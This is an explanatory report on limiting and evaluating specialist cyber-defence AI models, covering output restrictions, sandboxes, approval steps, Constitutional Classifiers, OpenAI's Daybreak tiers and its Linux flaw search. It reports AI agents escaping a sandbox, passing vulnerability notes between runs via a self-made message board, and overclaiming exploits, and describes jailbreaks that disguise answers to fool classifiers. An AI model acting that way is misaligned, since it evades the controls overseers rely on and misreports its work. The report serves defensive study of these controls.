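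At least one commercial defensive specialist has had some abilities removed. Microsoft trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to forget particular hazardous abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, but the model has a broad parent and the forgetting didn't make it narrow. A defender who wants to count the forgetting as a limit on the model's knowledge should ask Microsoft how much further training would undo it, and whether fine-tuning on an organisation's own reports would weaken it.

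## Limiting what the specialist can reach and do

A triage model has to keep much of its attack knowledge, and further training can bring back abilities that a builder tried to remove. The defender can still use the software and machines around the model to limit what it can do. The defender chooses the form of the model's output, its tools, the systems it may touch, how many steps and how much time it gets, what it remembers between tasks, and which actions need a person's approval.

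Most of these choices restore limits on action or resources. Limiting memory also restricts what the system knows while it works. These limits can keep the damage small if the model's aims are bad or if somebody hides instructions in its input, but they don't change the model's aims.

### A triage service that only returns a list

A service that reads forty flaw reports and ranks them by urgency could use a frontier model with all its abilities intact.

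The form of the output is the strongest limit here. The model returns the forty report numbers in some order, and a short program rejects anything else. Forty reports have 40! possible orders, so one list can carry at most

log₂(40!) ≈ 159 bits

of information, about as much as 20 characters of ordinary text. That leaves no room for a persuasive message or a complicated exploit. The service can still do harm by ranking a serious flaw last, and an instruction hidden in one of the reports might cause that. Engineers could check the ranking more easily if the model also explained each verdict in a paragraph, but then text written by strangers could influence what the engineers read.

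The listing service needs no tools. The harness puts the reports and the relevant code into the model's input, and the model can't fetch anything else. This directly limits what the model can do, but the model is less accurate whenever the harness supplies the wrong file.

The defender also has to decide which systems the service can reach. OpenAI advises its security customers to specify the authorised systems and actions, and to enforce those limits with permission profiles. A network rule works even if the model ignores its written instructions. Whether the model follows them depends partly on how well it learned to respect scope in training. The listing service needs read access to the queue of reports and a copy of the code, and no other connection.

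A budget limits the specialist's resources and stops long plans before they finish. The defender might allow one pass over the reports and ten minutes of computing. Time limits become weaker as models get faster. In the AI Security Institute's simulated break-in, a 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs but let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's finish.

A budget for each task doesn't stop a plan that continues from one task to the next, so the defender also has to limit the model's memory between tasks. If every batch starts with a clean input, the model has no earlier plan to resume. Triage still needs some record of earlier reports, because new ones often repeat them. The harness can search a database of these reports and show the model any likely duplicates, without letting the model write to the database.

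The ban on writing is important because agents could use any file or ticket that one run can write and another can read to pass on information about vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that, according to two OpenAI employees, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had created a message board, where they left information about vulnerabilities that later helped them get in.

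Approval is simple for the listing service because nothing happens until an engineer acts on the list. But if the engineer has time to read only ten of forty reports, the ranking is in effect the final decision on the other thirty. Checking a random sample of low-ranked reports would show how often the service ranks a serious flaw too low to be read.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has limited general models to an even smaller output than a ranked list. Its Constitutional Classifiers read conversations with Claude and produce a score that determines whether they are blocked. They mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

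Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and block, and had a language model generate examples of both. They added variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreaks to them. They then fine-tuned general models on the results, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a prototype and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for a version that needed little enough compute to deploy. One classifier judged the user's prompt, and a second scored the answer at every token. The surrounding software stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

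The classifiers benefit from the broad abilities of the models they were built from, because a dangerous request may be in French or worded indirectly. But the surrounding software uses only the classifiers' scores, so an attacker who fools a classifier can get a harmful answer past it but can't make it open a file or contact another computer.

The deployable version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not used in its training, compared with 14% when Claude had no classifiers. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. When 405 invited participants attacked the prototype for more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one found in a bug bounty programme, in which the company paid people to break the system.

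The prototype test also exposed a fault in the software around the classifiers. For a time, participants could receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it, because the software failed to stop the answer. A defender who relies on limiting a model's output has to test the software that enforces the limit as well as the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the first design. Attackers could get Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the question and answer together. This made successful attacks rarer but used 50% more compute.

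They then reduced the cost by adding a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. If h is the list of those numbers, the probe calculates

p = σ(w·h + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those conversations combines the two classifiers' scores with nearly equal weight.

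The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
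| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design uses 3.5% as much compute as the first. If the first design added about 24% to the compute needed to run Claude, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the final one adds less than 1%. It refuses 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the rate of false alarms can't be higher. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but they measured only 0.073% when they tested the first design themselves, so the real improvement in refusals is probably much smaller than their comparison suggests.

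The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but thin. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one serious jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a small classifier first.

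### A triage service that tests and patches

OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows what a service can do when it is allowed to act. The company built a system around GPT-6 Cyber, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) describes its five stages: finding possible flaws, running the software to test them, judging whether an attacker could exploit them, writing patches, and review by people. A triage service, which receives its reports from outside, could handle them with the last four stages.

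The next table compares such a service with the one that only returns a list.

| Choice | Returns a list | Tests and patches | Limit it can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Report numbers in order | Test results, exploits and patches | Action |
| Tools | None | Command line, compiler and debugger | Action |
| Systems | Read-only copies of reports and code | An isolated copy of the software that it can run and change | Action |
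| Budget | One pass and ten minutes | Hours of work and hundreds of dollars per flaw | Resources |
| Memory | Nothing kept | Notes on one flaw, deleted afterwards | Knowledge, and plans that span several tasks |
| Approval | An engineer acts on the list | A person approves every patch and any access outside the isolated copy | Action |

The second service gains evidence by reproducing flaws. OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 possible flaws they found. A listing service would have had to rank the other 584 by how plausible they looked. Some of those may be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger, so a triage service should rank them lower without deleting them.

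Testing also helps to judge severity and find duplicates. The agents produced 1,169 exploits that gave full control of a machine to someone who could already run programs on it. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI used the candidate patches to group these exploits into 948 separate cases. A listing service can only guess from the wording of two reports whether they describe the same flaw.

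The work cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $700 for each flaw the agents reproduced. An organisation that receives fifty reports a day couldn't afford to test them all at that price, but it could rank them with the listing service and test only those near the top.

To get this evidence, the defender gives up most of the limit on output. The service now produces working exploits, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them. It also writes patches that may run on thousands of machines the service cannot reach, so a bad patch can do harm outside the isolated copy, however well that copy is isolated.

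The limits on what the service can do now depend mostly on the sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. OpenAI's models have escaped from one. The company tells customers to keep security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly.

The final stage depends on how fast people can work, and the agents supplied far more evidence than people could act on in ten days. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches. After those ten days and a further manual check, the maintainers had fixed 61 flaws in the main version of Linux and had patches for another 43 waiting.

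### Daybreak's limits on the user

A defender who uses a private frontier model must also accept the developer's limits. In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its access programme for security work, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds the Cyber models for advanced research, exploit validation and security testing. Red covers offensive tasks as well as defensive ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

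Blue removes the filters around a general model but doesn't change how the model responds, so GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced security requests under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them under Red. TechRadar couldn't independently verify OpenAI's completion rates (*OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In a later test of exploiting remote systems, GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

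Applicants to either tier must prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI monitors use of the models, and since September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Access to Red requires separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* also reports IP allowlisting, which normally means a service accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reports that by November all Red customers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but only selected ones could use its successor.

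Nearly all these measures make it harder for a criminal to open or steal an account, but they don't limit what the model can do once an approved customer starts it. An approved network restricts where requests come from, but the agent may still be able to reach any system its harness allows. As customers move from ordinary access to Blue and then Red, OpenAI checks them more closely and restricts the model less.

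In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running its own models in its own evaluation, so checking the user's identity would not have prevented it. Similarly, the company that runs a triage service may have passed every check, but nobody has vetted the strangers who send it flaw reports. Security companies can also build Daybreak models into products for their clients, which puts another organisation between OpenAI and the people who use them.

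Customers mostly decide how to limit the model. OpenAI "strongly" encourages Codex customers to use auto-review, a mode that checks any action needing extra permissions before it runs and can block those likely to be destructive. OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for individuals but did not make auto-review compulsory. It added more controls of its own with GPT-6 Cyber, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The Vanguard USA also reports more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

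### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

A defender who sets all six limits well may still find them hard to keep. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give people information will lose out to systems that act, partly for economic reasons. Drivers who ask for directions would prefer a car that took them there. Similarly, a software company would rather have the flaws in its software fixed than get a list of them.

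Gwern's other reason is that agents think better, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or run a program. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by declining to act, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

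OpenAI's results on Linux support Gwern, since an agent that runs the code learns things it could not have learned by reading it. But many of the useful actions he lists happen inside the computation, such as concentrating on part of the input or deciding how long to work on it. The defender could allow the listing service some of these too, by letting it open any file in a read-only copy of the code and spend longer on difficult reports, without letting it change anything.

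In his proof, Gwern also judges a system only by how well it does its task. A testing service that solves more cases but breaks into a neighbouring system once in a thousand runs may be worse overall than one that never acts on anything beyond its input. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His argument is strongest against systems that can only advise, whereas Drexler's bounded services may act.

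A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that an organisation's most effective resource may be the AI system itself, so if people ask the system for the best plan, the plan may be to let the system act. A service that writes recommendations for handling an attack could propose this. The listing service can't propose it because its output can't include a plan.

### Whether approval makes defence too slow

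Waiting for people is the cost of approval, and it grows in importance as the rest of the work gets faster. Gwern uses Amdahl's law to make the point. If people account for a share r of the original time, automating everything else can speed up the whole process by at most

1/r.

Suppose a repair takes ten hours, including one hour of review by an engineer. Even if a service did the other nine hours of work instantly, repairs would be only ten times as fast.

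Defenders have reason to want more speed than that. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes threats "moving at machine speed". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports that Google's threat researchers found monthly disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since the start of the year. OpenAI now calls automated patch generation "essential".

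A defender can answer much of this objection by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo or have effects far away. Tests inside an isolated copy need no approval. A service could block a suspicious connection for a few minutes and have a person review the decision afterwards. It is usually worth waiting an hour for approval of a patch for customers' machines, because a faulty patch could disable all of them. OpenAI kept human review as the last stage of its Linux work.

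Ranking also shortens the wait for the most dangerous reports. If forty reports arrive during an attack and each takes an engineer fifteen minutes, the last one is finished after ten hours. If the five dangerous ones are ranked first, the engineer finishes them in 75 minutes. This works only if the ranking is right, so the two services depend on each other during an attack.

Some early evidence suggests that people can keep up. In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

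The more serious problem may be that people approve without checking. Gwern argues that the more users trust a system, the less they examine its answers, and that people who only supervise gradually lose the skill to correct its mistakes. An engineer who has approved 200 good patches will probably read the next one less carefully. Asking for fewer approvals helps. A defender can also slip a few deliberately faulty patches into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

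### Whether Blue's limits favour attackers

Some defenders object that access limits burden only the people who obey them. Tim Fernholz reports this complaint in a TechCrunch article, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* He quotes Max Justicz, a startup's technology chief who looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz said that OpenAI seemed to have recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. Fernholz adds that security professionals feel at a disadvantage if they can't use frontier technology while attackers can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. He doesn't name those professionals or report any test of the claim.

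But the same article reports that Justicz, using GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue, took two hours to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He had joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, and a criminal might not find it much harder to get in. If OpenAI loosened Blue without better identity checks, some of the benefit would go to attackers.

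Open-weight models also trail the best private ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well on cyber tasks as a Claude model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match later advances such as Mythos Preview. A defender on Blue therefore probably has a better model for finding and fixing flaws than an attacker who relies on open weights.

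That lead doesn't help when the better model refuses. On the remote exploitation test, Astra under Blue completed no tasks, while an older open-weight model without safeguards could at least have attempted them. The complaint is therefore fair for defenders who can't get into Red but need to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

A triage service that only ranks reports should work well enough under Blue, but a service that has to write exploits will need Red or an open-weight model on the defender's own machines. With an open-weight model, no outside company checks the users or monitors the agent, so the defender has to set and enforce every limit alone.

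## Judging the specialist against a general attacker

Limiting a specialist is worthwhile only if it does its job better than the other systems a defender could use. It must also do the job well enough to matter against an attacker, who may be using a general model of similar strength without limits. Most published comparisons leave out some of the systems needed to answer these questions, so a defender needs an acceptance test before deploying the specialist.

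### Five systems and one set of flaws

The test compares the specialist with its unmodified parent, the same parent with its refusals removed, a small open-weight model adapted to the task, and a narrow model trained from scratch. All five have the same budget, harness, tools, and written procedures. Every flaw in the test became public after all five models' training cutoffs.

The parent appears twice because a specialist can outscore it by being more skilled or by refusing less. If the permitted parent is the version with its refusals lifted, the gap splits into two parts:

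specialist − parent = (specialist − permitted parent) + (permitted parent − parent).

Suppose the parent finds 20% of the flaws, the permitted parent 60% and the specialist 65%. Of the specialist's 45-point gain over the parent, 40 points came from permission and only 5 from skill. The defender might then do better to apply for wider access to the parent than to pay for fine-tuning.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
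|---|---|
| Specialist and permitted parent | How much skill the security training added or cost |
| Permitted parent and unmodified parent | How much work the parent can do but refuses |
| Specialist and adapted small model | Whether a frontier parent is worth its price and the extra abilities the defender has to contain |
| Adapted small model and from-scratch model | What broad pretraining contributes, if the two models are about the same size |

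A model trained from scratch may be unable to use tools or follow written procedures. The defender can still compare it with the other models on one part of the job, such as giving a verdict on each function in a program.

A comparison can give both systems the same number of tokens or the same amount of money, and the choice may change which one does better. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. A defender deciding which system to use should compare them at equal cost, but equal tokens are better for working out what the training contributed.

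Old flaws make poor test material because a model may have read about them. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI published, reportedly fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The replacement flaws may also have been harder, so memory might explain only part of the drop. If a developer doesn't publish a model's training cutoff date, the defender can use flaws that became public after the model's release. The harness also needs to block internet access, or a model could look up the answer.

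Using only recent flaws makes the sample smaller. Every system is tested on the same flaws, so two systems differ only on the flaws that one finds and the other misses. If the specialist alone finds 14 and the permitted parent alone finds 6, that apparently large lead could be due to chance, because two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

The defender also has to check what each claimed success achieved. In an early run of OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux, the agents claimed 200 working exploits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), human reviewers found that 20 of them relied on a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Patches need similar care. The Hacker News (2026) cites research in which models such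 as Claude Opus 4.8 could struggle to fix a flaw fully or to avoid introducing new problems. A patch should count only if it blocks the original exploit and close variants, and the program still passes its ordinary tests.

### Skill and permission on RemoteExploitBench

RemoteExploitBench shows how refusals can distort a comparison. It tests whether a model can exploit flaws over a network in business software such as GitLab, which stores code, and the database PostgreSQL. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Its parent model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all of them under Daybreak Blue, which leaves its trained refusals in place.

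A model's score on such a test is

score = a × s,

where a is the share of tasks it attempts and s is its success rate on those. GPT-6 Cyber's score means that both a and s are at least 95%. For Astra, a is zero, so the score would be zero whether the model was incapable of the tasks or could have completed every one. Fine-tuning may have added a great deal of skill or almost none.

Other tests suggest that Astra is quite skilled when it doesn't refuse. Irregular tested it on current software with no planted flaws, and it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the specialist usually wins even when Astra doesn't refuse, which is evidence of a real gain in skill. But the tasks Astra accepts probably involve less attack work, so its results on them may not show how it would do on the tasks it refuses.

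The 95-point gap is still useful to a customer choosing between Astra under Blue and GPT-6 Cyber, because a refusal leaves the work undone. But it would be badly misleading as an estimate of the threat. An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can succeed as often as the model's skill allows, so a defender who read Astra's zero as a lack of skill would prepare for a much weaker opponent.

Lifting the refusals can be difficult. A defender with an open-weight parent can fine-tune it briefly to accept authorised security work, though this may change its skill slightly. If the parent is private, only its developer can lift the refusals. A customer who can't get a version that accepts this work should ask the developer to run that part of the test, and should treat the specialist's advantage in skill as unknown until that's done.

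### False alarms in ordinary code

As with malware detectors, precision falls sharply when the thing sought is rare, and nearly all real code is harmless. Let π be the share of functions that contain a flaw, r the system's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless functions that it flags. The precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In a program with 100,000 functions, 200 of them flawed, a system with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 160 flawed functions and 9,980 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms would be correct. At fifteen minutes per alarm, an engineer would need more than 2,500 hours to check them all. Perfect recall would raise that share of correct alarms to only about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 62%, and the engineer could check all 260 alarms in 65 hours.

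Dahiya and colleagues report false-positive rates of 10–50% for frontier models, or 15–46% in their detailed results. They define the rate as the share of harmless functions that a model wrongly flags, which is f in the formula. They also claim a rate below 20% for their system that tests running web applications. People also use "false-positive rate" for the share of alarms that are wrong, and this last figure presumably has that meaning, because the test has no fixed set of harmless items to count.

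Their single-function test contained 78 flawed functions and 72 harmless ones. The last column below applies each model's measured rates to the program with 200 flaws in 100,000 functions.

| Model | Flawed functions found | Harmless functions flagged | Precision in the test | Precision in the large program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense | 85% | 9.7% | 90% | 1.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15.3% | 85% | 1.1% |
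| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43.1% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 45.8% | 68% | 0.4% |

The Defense model, a fine-tuned specialist, is clearly the best of these, but an engineer would still have to read nearly sixty of its alarms to find one real flaw. Its 90% precision depends on a test set in which more than half of the functions were flawed.

These projections may be too pessimistic if the harmless functions in the benchmark look more suspicious than ordinary code. A defender can check by running the system on a sample of its own code and having engineers judge every alarm. By the rule of three, the system would have to scan about 3,000 harmless functions without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Even if it had raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 72 harmless functions, a rate of 4% would still have been plausible.

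A second stage that tests each alarm can make up for a noisy first stage. Suppose the defender runs the code behind all 10,140 alarms, and the test confirms 90% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 144 real flaws and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 1.6% to 59%.

OpenAI's search of Linux suggests that agents can do much better than models that judge one function at a time. Its agents first narrowed the kernel's 40 million lines of code to about 2.8 million (7%), then reported 2,308 possible flaws. If a function averages 30 lines, which is only a guess, they searched about 93,000 functions. Even if all 584 flaws that they couldn't reproduce were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be about 0.6%.

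The actual false-alarm rate may be lower still. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that mistaken analysis accounted for only 3% of the cases that the agents couldn't reproduce. That would mean about 18 false alarms, a rate of 0.02%, though the explanation comes from OpenAI. The search also can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

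### What the open-weight gap is worth

An attacker can do a great deal without a specialist model. In AISI's simulated break-in, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra, also a general model, in all 12, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Both models' safeguards were off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes, so the results indicate what an attacker could do with a similar model whose safeguards no longer work.

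The simulated network had no security staff, and Help Net Security notes that it was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that it may have been more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

If an attacker can't get a private model to help, the best alternative is probably an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months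 older, on a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks, but its gap on long attacks was probably more than seven months. It did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but trying again a few times solved that.

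The gap may change. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model. It outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If a gap of four to seven months applied to Astra, which reached its first customers in early September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Fakti reports that AISI thinks open-weight models with comparable cyber abilities may appear in 2027.

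A defender can't use the whole lead, because a flaw stays open until the patch is on the machine:

usable lead = gap − wait for the specialist − time to find and fix flaws − time to install patches.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber about nine weeks after Astra began to reach customers. If the gap is four months, or about 17 weeks, a defender who waits for the specialist has eight weeks left. A company that needs 13 weeks to update all its machines would finish five weeks too late, even if it found and fixed the flaws instantly. With a gap of seven months, or about 30 weeks, it would finish eight weeks early. This is a strong reason to start with the general parent, if it can do the work, and add the specialist later.

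Even this estimate applies only to undisclosed flaws. Once a patch is public, attackers can study what it changed, so they no longer need a model that is good at finding flaws. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI's view that within a few years "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". The Hacker News reports that AI has already shortened the time between disclosure and exploitation. Defenders may therefore have almost no lead on a published flaw. Haigh advises organisations to address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

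An attacker may also have access to the defender's parent model, perhaps through a stolen account. The defender then has no lead in capability but can still act first. Two systems with the same parent are likely to find many of the same flaws, so patching what the specialist finds removes some of the flaws the attacker's model would have found.

The acceptance test can measure how many serious flaws a general attacker could still find after engineers apply the specialist's patches. The defender gives the permitted parent model the repaired code, a generous budget and an isolated copy of the system, then counts the serious flaws it finds. The defender can repeat this with the strongest open-weight model. A specialist that finds fewer flaws overall may be the better choice if it leaves fewer that an attacker could find.

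Passing this test gives protection only until a stronger model arrives. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the general model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. After Mozilla had used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws. These totals can't be used to rank the two models, because the code and probably the budgets differed. But they show that a search with one generation of models can leave many flaws for the next to find.

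### Flaws found and flaws fixed

An attacker can still use any flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Linux but nobody fixed. The counts below come from several reports on the search, and the last two counts are from when OpenAI finished its analysis, after ten days.

| Result of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Separate flaws with a working exploit that gives full control | 948 |
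| Of those 948, flaws that were previously unknown | 588 |
| Critical flaws reported to the maintainers with candidate patches | 304 |
| Of the 948, flaws with patches waiting | 43 |
| Of the 948, flaws fixed in the main version of Linux | 61 |

The maintainers had therefore fixed about 6% of the exploitable flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber may not have contributed to those fixes. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were new and 360 were already known. Help Net Security reports that people were already discussing 299 of the flaws in public, not counting the 61 fixed ones, and the two groups add up to exactly 360. TechRadar also lists the 61 among the flaws that weren't new. If the match is not a coincidence, the maintainers had not yet fixed any of the 588 new flaws in the main version, and at most 43 of the new flaws had patches waiting.

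Ten days is a short time, and OpenAI sent the most serious flaws first, at the Linux community's suggestion. The low count shows that repair is slower than discovery, since the agents listed the possible flaws in only 12 hours. The Vanguard USA relays a claim from CyberScoop that the owners had patched all the flaws, but this conflicts with the count of 61.

If people outside OpenAI already knew of 38% of the exploitable flaws, an attacker could plausibly have found some of them too. This makes it more important to fix flaws quickly and weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret until it is convenient to fix.

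The Linux results also can't show how much the fine-tuning helped. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tool, but Sol is the parent of an older specialist. The results lack a comparison with a permitted version of Astra, which might have come close to 948 without the specialist fine-tuning.

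Repairs went faster for Firefox. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the model's findings, while ITPro says Mozilla had patched all 81. According to Clubic, the model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought, the kind of correction a triage service should make.

Mozilla has the advantage of controlling both its code and the updates that most users install automatically. A fix in the main version of Linux has to pass through the companies that package Linux and the makers of devices that run it, and some old devices will never receive the fix. Maintainers also have limited time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an initiative that pays for expert review of AI findings, starts from the premise that "discovery alone does not protect users".

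A defender can apply the same distinction in a trial by recording when the specialist reported each flaw, when an engineer confirmed it, when a patch passed its tests and when the last affected machine installed the patch. If most of the delay comes after the specialist's report, a model that finds twice as many flaws will mainly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.
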